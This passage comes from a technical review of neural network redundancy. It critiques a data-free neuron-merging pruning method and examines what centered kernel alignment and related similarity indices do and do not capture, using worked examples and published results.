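Suppose two ReLU neurons both have incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 1 and zero bias. For an input of 1, they contribute 1 + 1 = 2. Their distance is zero, and the merged neuron has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, so it also contributes 2. This works because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. With tanh, the merged neuron would contribute tanh(2) = 0.96, while the original pair would contribute 2 tanh(1) = 1.52. Srinivas and Babu's rule, which adds the outgoing weights instead, is exact for both functions.

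When one of the two neurons is already the result of a merger, IFM weights the average of their outgoing weights by group size. For example, three copies with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weights 1, 1 and 4 together contribute 6 for an input of 1. Merging the first two gives a neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1. Adding the third gives an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of (2 × 1 + 1 × 4)/3 = 2, which keeps the contribution at 6. A plain average of 1 and 4 would give 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix would produce this error because it resets every group size to 1 on each pass, so the sizes need to carry over between passes.

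### Where the distance goes wrong

A small distance is supposed to mean that a merger is harmless. For ReLU neurons with zero bias, it's easy to find pairs for which the two come apart:

| Incoming and outgoing weights of the pair | Distance | Contribution at input 1 | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 5) and (1, −2) | 49 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) | 9.56 | 2 | 3.125 |

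The pair in the second row consists of exact duplicates with different outgoing weights. Merging them would not change the network's output, but the distance is large because equation 6 counts the difference in outgoing weights as a mismatch. Srinivas and Babu's score for this pair is zero.

In the last row, one neuron has four times the incoming weights of the other and a quarter of the outgoing weights. Both contribute the same amount for every input, so one neuron could replace both. IFM computes a large distance between them, and if it merged them anyway, the new neuron would have incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight 0.625, and would contribute 3.125 instead of their combined 2. Srinivas and Babu dealt with this case in 2015. Before comparing ReLU neurons, they scale each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and multiply its outgoing weights by the original length, which turns both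 neurons into (1, 1).

IFM can also create mismatches. After two copies of (1, 1) merge into (2, 1), a third copy is at distance 1 from the result, although it was at distance 0 from each of the two original copies. Four copies would merge completely, in pairs. Neurons whose weights are all close to zero never have this problem, since their sum is also close to zero.

Equation 6 also leaves out the biases. The tent function from the previous section uses neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, both with incoming and outgoing weight 1, so their distance is zero. If we merge them and add up their biases, we get $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which cancels the remaining neuron's contribution of $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and makes the output zero everywhere. Treating the bias as one more incoming weight, as Srinivas and Babu do in their score, would prevent this.

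The stopping rule is relative, so the count of features depends on the most distant pair in the layer as well as on $\beta$. Consider three neurons with incoming weights 1, 2 and 4, outgoing weight 1 and zero bias. The smallest distance is 1 and the largest is 9, so with $\beta = 0.1$ nothing merges and the count is 3. Now add a fourth neuron with incoming weight 11. The largest distance rises to 100, the first three neurons merge into one with incoming weight 7, and the count falls to 2. Adding a neuron has lowered the layer's measured complexity. (All four are rescaled copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so one neuron would be enough in either layer.)

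### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers apply batch normalisation between a filter and its ReLU. This operation subtracts the mean of the filter's totals, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, the network uses stored values for the mean and standard deviation. Chen and colleagues ignore normalisation layers when they match weights and don't explain what happens to a merged filter's stored values.

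This matters even for exact duplicates. Suppose two identical filters have mean 1, standard deviation 1, scale 1, shift 0 and outgoing weight 1. On an input that gives each a total of 3, each produces 2 after normalisation, so together they contribute 4. Summing their incoming weights raises the total to 6. The merged filter then contributes 6 − 1 = 5 with the old mean and standard deviation, or (6 − 2)/2 = 2 with newly computed ones, which are both 2, instead of the original 4. The merger is exact if one first absorbs the normalisation into each filter's weights and bias. Here each filter gets a bias of −1, so the merged filter has a bias of −2 and contributes 6 − 2 = 4.

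Batch normalisation also affects the distances. Multiplying a filter's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect after batch normalisation with freshly computed statistics, so the size of those weights is largely arbitrary. Two filters with equal weights can compute different features if their learned scales and shifts differ.

Other pruning methods handle normalisation as a separate step. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) folds the removed channels into the remaining ones, then resets the stored means and variances and recomputes them on a set of images. It reports results before and after the recomputation, which separates the effect of choosing channels from the effect of correcting the statistics. *Vanishing Feature* finds that normalisation after pruning significantly improves performance when most of the network has been removed. However, recomputing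 statistics requires data, which IFM was designed to do without.

### What IFM found on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time.

IFM reduced this network to 23.03% of its parameters, while test accuracy fell from 93.51% to 91.78%, which means about 27% more errors. A layer's weights connect its neurons to those of the previous layer, so removing half the neurons in every layer removes about three quarters of the weights. If every layer lost the same share of its features, keeping 23% of the parameters would mean keeping about 48% of the features.

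Larger VGG networks could lose more before accuracy suffered. Chen and colleagues report that ResNet18, a residual network, could lose up to 60% of its parameters without a significant effect on accuracy. To compare networks, they chose the largest $\beta$ that kept test accuracy above 95% of its original value. For VGG16 that limit would be 88.8%, which is a generous definition of "equivalent". They therefore used test data to choose $\beta$, although the merging itself needs none.

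Chen and colleagues believe that IFM is the first pruning method to need neither data nor any change to training, before or after pruning. Srinivas and Babu, however, also merged neurons without data and report no retraining, which undercuts this claim. Chen and colleagues cite Srinivas and Babu's paper as an example of pruning single connections, but its method removes whole neurons.

In a second experiment, they swapped the features that weight matching had identified as equivalent, along with all of those features' weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. They then tested networks along the straight line between the original and swapped weights, and accuracy stayed level. For comparison, they also swapped the same number of randomly chosen features.

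Halfway along the line between the original and swapped weights, both neurons of a swapped pair have the average of the pair's two sets of incoming weights, and likewise for outgoing weights. In a ReLU layer without batch normalisation, such a pair contributes exactly what IFM's merged neuron would. The swap test therefore repeats the merging test at its midpoint and adds less than it seems to. Any pair of neurons with nearly equal weights will pass it, including a pair that has no effect on the network's output.

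Chen and colleagues then plotted feature complexity by layer. It rises through the first layers, peaks in the middle and falls towards the end. They suggest that the last layers forget features, or combine many simple ones into a few complex ones, but leave the question open. Part of the rise follows from the architecture, because a layer can't have more distinct features than filters, and VGG16 has 64 filters in each of its first two layers and 512 in each of its last six. The fall is more informative because the width stays at 512 throughout it.

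Finally, they used guided backpropagation to see what groups of equivalent features respond to. This method traces activity back through the network to the parts of an image that caused it, keeping only positive gradients. One group in the middle of VGG16 responded to the cabins of trucks, another to the wheels and a third to the containers. A fourth responded to the legs of horses, cats and dogs. The resulting pictures show that some groups contain working features, but not that the members of a group are interchangeable, because each picture combines the gradients of the whole group, and a single strong member could produce it.

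### Learned copies or dead filters

In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, the smallest distance between two of the 512 features was $2 \times 10^{-15}$. Since equation 6 uses squares, the two sets of thousands of weights differ by a vector of length only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. This difference is about as large as rounding errors for weights of ordinary size. Two working filters that started from different random weights would have had to converge almost to the last digit to be this close, whereas two filters whose weights had all shrunk to zero would match without having learned anything.

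Such filters are common in some networks. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied networks with batch normalisation and ReLU and counted the filters that no training image activated. When they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, 83% to 86% of the network's filters were inactive, including 95% to 99% of those in the last six convolutional layers. The test error was 6.5% to 7.2%, close to that of Chen and colleagues' network before merging.

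Their explanation starts with filters that respond to only a few images. Because of the ReLU, such a filter receives a gradient only from those images, while regularisation shrinks its weights at every step. If the gradients are too rare, the filter dies. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) also attributes collapsed filters to the combination of batch normalisation and ReLU. Once a filter can no longer learn, only weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, still acts on it.

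The evidence that this happened in Chen and colleagues' network is indirect. They used SGD with a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, a setting at which Mehta and colleagues found no inactive filters in a smaller network. With SGD, inactive filters appeared only at stronger weight decay, making up about 8% of filters at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 27% at $10^{-3}$. With Adam, wider networks had more inactive filters, so VGG16 may have some where the smaller network had none, but neither study measured this.

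Weight decay would also have been slow. With Chen and colleagues' settings (a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9), it shrinks a weight that has no gradient by about 0.01% per step. They don't report the batch size, but with 128 images per batch, 150 epochs would leave such a weight at about 4% of its starting size, far too large for a distance of $10^{-15}$. Reaching that distance would take about five times as many steps, or something else that pushes filters together or towards zero.

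Noise in the gradients could do this. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, point out that two neurons with equal incoming and outgoing weights receive equal updates, so they stay equal for the rest of training. Similarly, a neuron with zero weights and bias stays at zero if its activation function passes through the origin. They show that the random errors in SGD's gradients can pull a network towards such states. For a single weight, zero attracts if

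$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} D''(0) > 0$$

where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at zero and $D''(0)$ measures how quickly the noise grows as the weight moves away from zero. If the noise grows quickly enough, the weight can collapse to zero even though the loss is at a local maximum there.

Their experiments are better evidence for learned copies than the smallest distance in VGG16. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version, and replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU allows extra rescaling of the weights. They divided the squared distance between two neurons by the average of their squared sizes, so two tiny neurons with unrelated weights are far apart. Several layers still contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights, and the neurons in each cluster also had similar outgoing weights. The study counted vanishing neurons separately,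 so trained networks can contain both copies and dead neurons.

Deleting the neurons that IFM selects, instead of merging them, would show whether they are dead or working copies. Deleting dead neurons would do no harm, but deleting working copies would remove part of the next layer's input unless the remaining neuron took over their share. Srinivas and Babu ran this control for their own method on a spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons. The method broke down completely without the transfer of outgoing weights, so the deleted neurons had been contributing, at least in that small network. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison for VGG16.

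### ImageNet, and the link between complexity and accuracy

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, IFM could remove only about 5% of the parameters in VGG networks and about 10% in ResNet50. Chen and colleagues conclude that networks learn more complex features for harder tasks.

The dead-filter account predicts the same pattern, because on a harder task more filters keep receiving gradients and survive. When Mehta and colleagues trained VGG16 on ImageNet with Adam, they could remove only 292 of its 4,224 convolutional filters, or 7%, compared with more than 80% on CIFAR-10. Both studies suggest that the large reductions on CIFAR-10 come from using a large network for an easy problem, so one shouldn't expect them elsewhere.

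In an early version of their paper, Chen and colleagues listed as a finding that networks with the same structure perform better if their feature complexity is higher. The published abstract omits this. The remaining evidence is a comparison of two sets of weights for ResNet50, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.86%. As IFM merged more features, the accuracy of the better network fell faster, which they interpret as a sign of more diverse features. But the two networks were also trained differently. This could have changed the sizes of the weights, and therefore the distances that IFM uses, without making the features more diverse, and a comparison of only two networks can't rule that out.

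Chen, Kunin and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the learning rate high for different lengths of time before lowering it. The networks with the longer initial phase had fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy, on average over eight runs. In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, a small network had a test error of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 both with SGD, when every filter was active, and with Adam, when 71% were inactive. So the number of distinct features doesn't predict accuracy, even when the architecture is fixed.

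All of these experiments are on image classifiers, and Chen and colleagues call this a major limitation of their own work. The experiments don't show how much of a large language model one could merge.

### Weights or activations

Later methods also rely on merging but differ in what they compare. *RED++* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2021) still compares weights. It hashes individual weight values to expose repetition, then removes the redundant operations without using data. It reports results on ResNets and on two families of compact image classifiers, MobileNets and EfficientNets.

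*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) compares activations on a batch of sample inputs instead. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation and merges two neurons if the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors exceeds a threshold and the neurons are active on nearly the same samples. The cosine doesn't depend on scale, so the neurons (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) match perfectly. Activations also include the effects of biases, and of batch normalisation if recorded after it. However, two neurons that match on the samples may differ on other inputs.

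Neither comparing weights nor comparing activations is clearly better in general. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) tries grouping neurons by weights and by activations, with and without training data, and reports that its variants outperform structured pruning, which removes neurons without merging them.

With any of these comparisons, a successful merger shows that the network can do without one of the two neurons once the other has been adjusted. A failed merger is much weaker evidence that the network needs both. The two may be rescaled copies that the method didn't recognise, or one may be redundant because several other neurons together compute the same thing, in which case no single neuron would be close to it.

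## What CKA measures and what it overlooks

Comparing neurons in pairs misses information that several neurons supply together, so similarity indices compare whole representations instead. Whether a high score between two layers, or between a layer before and after some change, is a sign of redundancy depends on what the score measures. The most widely used index is centered kernel alignment (CKA), usually in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues recommended in 2019.

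### From two activation matrices to one number

For two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, computed on the same inputs, linear CKA takes three steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron's activations average zero.
2. Form the two RSMs, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$.
3. Multiply the RSMs entry by entry and add up the products. Divide the sum by the value that makes the score of any representation with itself equal to 1.

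In symbols, with $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ for the sum of entrywise products and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ for the square root of a matrix's summed squared entries:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle XX^\top, XX^\top\rangle\,\langle YY^\top, YY^\top\rangle}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The first form treats each RSM as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which lies between 0 and 1 for RSMs of this kind. The second form computes the same number from the features. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the dot product of the two lists equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$.

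In the two-bit network, centring turns the column for $a$ into (−½, −½, ½, ½) and the column for $b$ into (−½, ½, −½, ½). Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. If we delete the neuron for $b$ and compare the layer before and after, the numerator of CKA is 1² + 0² = 1 and the denominator is √2 × 1, so CKA is 0.71.

A rotation $R$ doesn't affect the score, because $XR(XR)^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying all of $X$ by one number doesn't affect it either, because the numerator and denominator change by the same factor, and centring removes any constant added to a neuron's activations. Rescaling a single neuron does change the score. If we multiply neuron 1 by 10 and compare the result with the original layer, CKA is 101/(√2 × √10,001), which is again 0.71, even though the next layer can undo the rescaling but not the deletion.

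Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different measure of how similar two inputs are, usually the RBF kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the layer's responses to the two inputs and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel and the inner product gave similar results in most of their experiments, and most later work has used the inner product version, called linear CKA.

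### Canonical correlation, Procrustes distance and RSA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the correlations or their squares. The weights can undo any invertible linear map applied to $X$ or $Y$, so such maps don't change the score. Two variants reduce the influence of low-variance directions. SVCCA discards them before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activations.

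Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one representation to lie as close as possible to the other. It ignores rotation, and dividing each matrix by its norm first makes it ignore overall scale too. It then ignores the same changes as CKA, but measures the remaining difference in another way.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A common form computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two representations, then correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the result. If the correlation uses ranks, neither does any other change that keeps the distances in the same order.

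### Why strong directions dominate

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of the two layers' principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$ of $X$, and let $u_i$ be that component's values across the inputs, scaled to length 1. With $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for the same quantities in $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

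CCA with squared correlations uses the same sum but leaves out the variances, so CKA is a weighted form of CCA in which a match between two high-variance components counts for much more than a match between two low-variance ones.

The weighting has a simple consequence for deletion. If $Y$ is $X$ with some of its principal components removed, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}$$

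A feature's variance grows with the square of its scale, and the formula squares the variance. A feature 10 times as large as another therefore has 100 times the variance and 10,000 times the weight.

The table gives the CKA between the two-bit network's hidden layer before and after we delete one neuron, both for the original network and for the version that multiplies $a$ by 10 and compensates in the readout.

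| Network | Deleted neuron | CKA before and after | What the readout has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $b$ | 0.71 | $b$ |
| Original | $a$ | 0.71 | $a$ |
| $a$ scaled by 10 | $b$ | 0.99995 | $b$ |
| $a$ scaled by 10 | $a$ | 0.01 | $a$ |

Each row describes the loss of one of two bits. In the third row, an experimenter relying on CKA would call the neuron for $b$ redundant, although no other neuron carries information about $b$.

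The alternatives do only somewhat better here. After normalisation, the squared Procrustes distance in the third row is 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 2, or about 0.5% of its range, compared with 0.005% for the drop in CKA. CCA, averaged over the smaller number of neurons as Kornblith and colleagues define it, gives a perfect score because the remaining neuron has a perfect counterpart in the full layer.

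### Deleting components and changing seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran the deletion experiment on a real network. They removed the principal components of a layer of BERT base, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as input, to tell positive from negative film reviews. To decide when an index had detected the damage, they compared its score with the distance it gives between two BERT models that differ only in their random seed.

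For the last layer, the CKA distance crossed this threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, leaving about 23 of the 768. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance crossed its threshold when about 85% of components had been removed and the probe's accuracy was 70%. PWCCA crossed its threshold at about 55% removed, when accuracy was 75%.

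On this evidence PWCCA looks best, but it did badly in their other test, which compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another trained from a different seed, averaged over five such pairs. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of the two models are further apart than the seventh layer is from any other layer of its own model. Under CKA, the two seventh layers are closer to each other than the seventh layer is to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model. Under Procrustes distance, this is true only for layers four or five apart. An index that gives weak components more weight is more sensitive to their loss, but also to variation between seeds.

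That variation may or may not be noise, so Ding and colleagues replaced both intuitive tests with a measure of how consistently, across a set of representations, a larger distance between two of them goes with a larger difference in their behaviour. The numbers below are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

| What varies | Behaviour measured | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
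|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on a test set designed to defeat shortcuts | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

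The third row changes how to interpret the seed test. Those hundred models had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the harder sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. So part of the difference that PWCCA and Procrustes distance detected between seeds was a real difference in behaviour. None of the indices is of much use in the last two rows.

Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's weakness to the same squaring as in the two-bit network. If two representations share their principal components and differ only in the strengths of those components, squared Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences in strength. CKA depends instead on products of squared strengths, so the largest strengths dominate the result.

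### Moving a few points

Strong directions can also come from a handful of inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, split a layer's responses into two groups, shifted one of the groups by the same vector, and calculated the CKA between the original and the shifted representation. As the shift grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

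Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in group $S$, $\bar{x}_S$ is that group's average response before the shift, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all responses. $D$ estimates how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. The original layer's responses are centred, so it doesn't matter which of the two groups moves.

The weighting explains the limit. Once the shift is large enough, the component that separates the two groups is by far the strongest in the shifted representation. CKA then mostly measures how prominent that separation was in the original layer. If the shifted group is a single image out of 10,000, with a response of average length and $D = 25$, the limit is 5/9,999, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 responses haven't moved relative to one another.

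The shift may not affect the next layer, which computes weighted sums of the activations. A shift at right angles to all of that layer's weight vectors leaves the sums unchanged. Davari and colleagues also tested a shift that kept the classes apart. They recorded the last hidden layer of a nine-layer image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, where flat boundaries classified about 91% of the images correctly, and moved one class away without crossing any boundary. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to nearly 0, but the same boundaries still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. Moving a single image also brought CKA to nearly 0, but the image had to move much farther.

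These shifts were artificial, but in a further experiment Davari and colleagues retrained the network to keep its original outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they raised the similarity of all pairs of layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They could also make the table of scores look like a Christmas tree or a sword. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network with raised similarities showed that some images from one class had moved far away from all the others, although the training objective did not specify this solution.

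The retraining did alter the features, so the change in CKA was appropriate. But the experiment shows that a network's performance or behavior can't be inferred from a pattern of CKA scores. Davari and colleagues don't mean to discredit CKA, since some of the harmful transformations may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together.

### A few images behind blocks of similar layers

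At least one such case arises without manipulation. In very deep or very wide networks, CKA often rates long blocks of consecutive layers as nearly identical, which suggests that most of those layers are redundant. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that a single principal component accounts for most of the variance within a block, and that a few images produce that component. Most images have very small values on it, but some have values orders of magnitude above the median.

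These dominant images look alike. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different seed. Plain blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly, but plain white images did not.

Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed CKA on the same networks without the dominant images. Removing the top 10% made the blocks disappear in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. The layers share a strong response to a certain background colour, but the near-perfect scores don't show that they treat the other images alike. Penalising the first principal component during training also removed the blocks, without harming accuracy on new images.

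### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two images with similar pixels will usually produce similar activations in an early layer, whatever the layer's weights. Two networks can therefore have similar RSMs simply because they received the same images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNet18 and 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two scrambled networks by adding heavy random noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the two scrambled networks, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

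Their correction treats each RSM as a multiple of the inputs' own similarity matrix plus a remainder. They estimate the multiple by regression, subtract it, adjust the remainder to make it a valid similarity matrix again, and compute CKA on the adjusted remainders. The scrambled pair then scores 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

In a larger test, they compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, the share rose from 24% with ordinary CKA to 50% with the corrected version. For RSA, it rose from 2% to 25%. In the last four blocks, no version could distinguish the trained pairs from the random ones, possibly because the two datasets contain different classes and the late features really differ.

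The correction subtracts accidental similarities between a network's inputs, but it also subtracts similarities that the network may need to preserve.

A more specific form of the problem arises when two properties of the inputs are correlated. Suppose one network keeps only bit $a$ and another keeps only bit $b$. CKA between them is 0 if all four inputs are equally common in the test set, but 1 if the test set contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). For two single neurons, CKA equals the squared correlation of their activations, so if each bit is 1 half of the time and the two agree on 95% of inputs, the correlation is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81. Subtracting the input similarities doesn't help, because the two features still can't be told apart on inputs where they coincide. The remedy is to test on inputs where the two properties are uncorrelated.

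### What CKA does well

Kornblith and colleagues chose linear CKA for the narrower job of finding corresponding layers in networks that start from different random weights. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer of another. They counted a match as correct if the two layers were at the same depth.

| Index | Correct layer found |
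|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalisation in step 3 | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

This success comes from the same weighting that causes problems elsewhere. When two of these networks were compared, the strongest components matched well and the weaker ones didn't. In the last hidden layer, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, one for each class. An index that counts all components equally mostly compares the parts in which the networks differ. CKA's advantage is smaller in other architectures. In Transformers, all the indices identified corresponding layers better than chance, and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

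Matching layers is also an easier task for a similarity index than judging redundancy. The index only has to give the right layer the highest score, whereas a claim that a feature is redundant depends on what a score of 0.95 or 0.99 leaves out. Kornblith and colleagues did claim that layers were redundant in one network, which they had made eight times deeper by repeating layers. CKA rated more than half of its layers as very similar to the last one. To check the claim, they trained a classifier on each layer's activations and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the similar layers did add little.

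### Which index tracks behaviour

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual outputs between networks that differ only in their seed. Three check whether it can separate groups of networks trained on differently altered data, with one test each for random labels, artificial shortcuts that give the label away, and augmented inputs. In the shortcut test, the networks process inputs with randomly assigned shortcuts, so the shortcut no longer indicates the true label. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers.

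CKA's performance depends heavily on the case, as these results for one architecture and dataset per field show. A perfect result is 1 in every row. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the others measure how well the scores separate the groups.

| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
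| Difference in outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a rarely used measure based on whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both representations, did best for images. No measure did well everywhere. Two versions of Procrustes distance often gave quite different results, even though they differ only in whether the matrices are normalised first.

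The success of neighbour-based measures suggests a way to improve CKA. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, keep only each input's nearest neighbours in the RSM and fix the total similarity in each row, so that a single outlier has less influence. When two clusters of points move apart, CKA falls while their index settles at a fairly high value. Their index also doesn't show the blocks of similar layers that CKA shows in a ResNet50. On the ReSi tests, their index ranked first for images and plain CKA ranked first for text, while several local measures tied for graphs.

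An index that uses only the nearest neighbour would still miss the deletion of the neuron for $b$, however. In the network with $a$ scaled by 10, the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (0, 1), at a distance of 1, while the two inputs with $a = 1$ are at least 10 away. After we delete the neuron for $b$, (0, 1) is still the nearest. The same is true for the other three inputs, so the index would report a perfect match.

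Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extend CKA in another direction, by combining several layers before comparing networks. They rescale each layer's centred RSM so that its rows become probabilities of moving from one input to another, and multiply the matrices of the chosen layers. In the product, two inputs tend to count as similar if a chain of inputs connects them, with each step short in one of the layers. Their results on ReSi's first two tests are mixed:

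| Test and network | CKA | Multi-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Difference in accuracy, SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference in accuracy, ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Difference in accuracy, VGG19 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference in outputs, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Difference in outputs, SmolLM2 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The largest gain is for BERT on differences in accuracy, but BERT's correlation falls on differences in outputs. All these figures are uncertain because each correlation uses 45 pairs formed from only ten networks. Even if these pairs were independent, a correlation would have to reach about 0.3 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the VGG19 correlations reaches that. Layers from all depths worked best for differences in accuracy and the deepest layers for differences in outputs, so a user has to know in advance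 which kind of behaviour matters.

Khandait and Gerken also tried the two tests that every index had failed in Ding and colleagues' study. The rank correlation rose from 0.23 with CKA to 0.41 for sentences with antonyms, and from 0.12 to 0.20 for sentences with numbers. They didn't repeat the test that deletes principal components, so it remains unclear whether combining layers helps CKA detect the loss of a weak feature that the network needs.

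## Networks that compute the same function but score as different

In the two-bit network with $a$ scaled by 10, deleting the neuron for $b$ destroys an output but leaves CKA at 0.99995. CKA can also be close to 0 for two networks with identical outputs. This happens when one copy of the original two-bit network has its neuron for $a$ scaled by 10, another has its neuron for $b$ scaled by 10, and each copy's readout compensates for the scaling. Both copies still output $(a, b)$ for every input.

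After centring, the columns for $a$ and $b$ have lengths 10 and 1 in the first copy, and 1 and 10 in the second. Columns for different bits have a dot product of 0, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(10 \times 1)^2 + (1 \times 10)^2}{\sqrt{10^4 + 1}\,\sqrt{10^4 + 1}} = \frac{200}{10{,}001} \approx 0.02$$

Copying neurons has the same effect on CKA as scaling them. Suppose the first network has 100 neurons for $a$, each with the original incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 0.01. The RSM is a sum with one term per neuron, so the 100 copies contribute exactly as much as one neuron scaled by 10. If the second network has 100 neurons for $b$, CKA is again 0.02. Redundancy lowers the score only when it is uneven. If both neurons have equally many copies, CKA doesn't change, because it ignores overall scale.

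Dividing every column by its length before computing CKA brings the two rescaled networks back to a score of 1, although rotating a layer would then change its score. The copies all have the same length already, so this doesn't correct for them and CKA stays at 0.02. One would have to merge the copies first.

### Essential and auxiliary features

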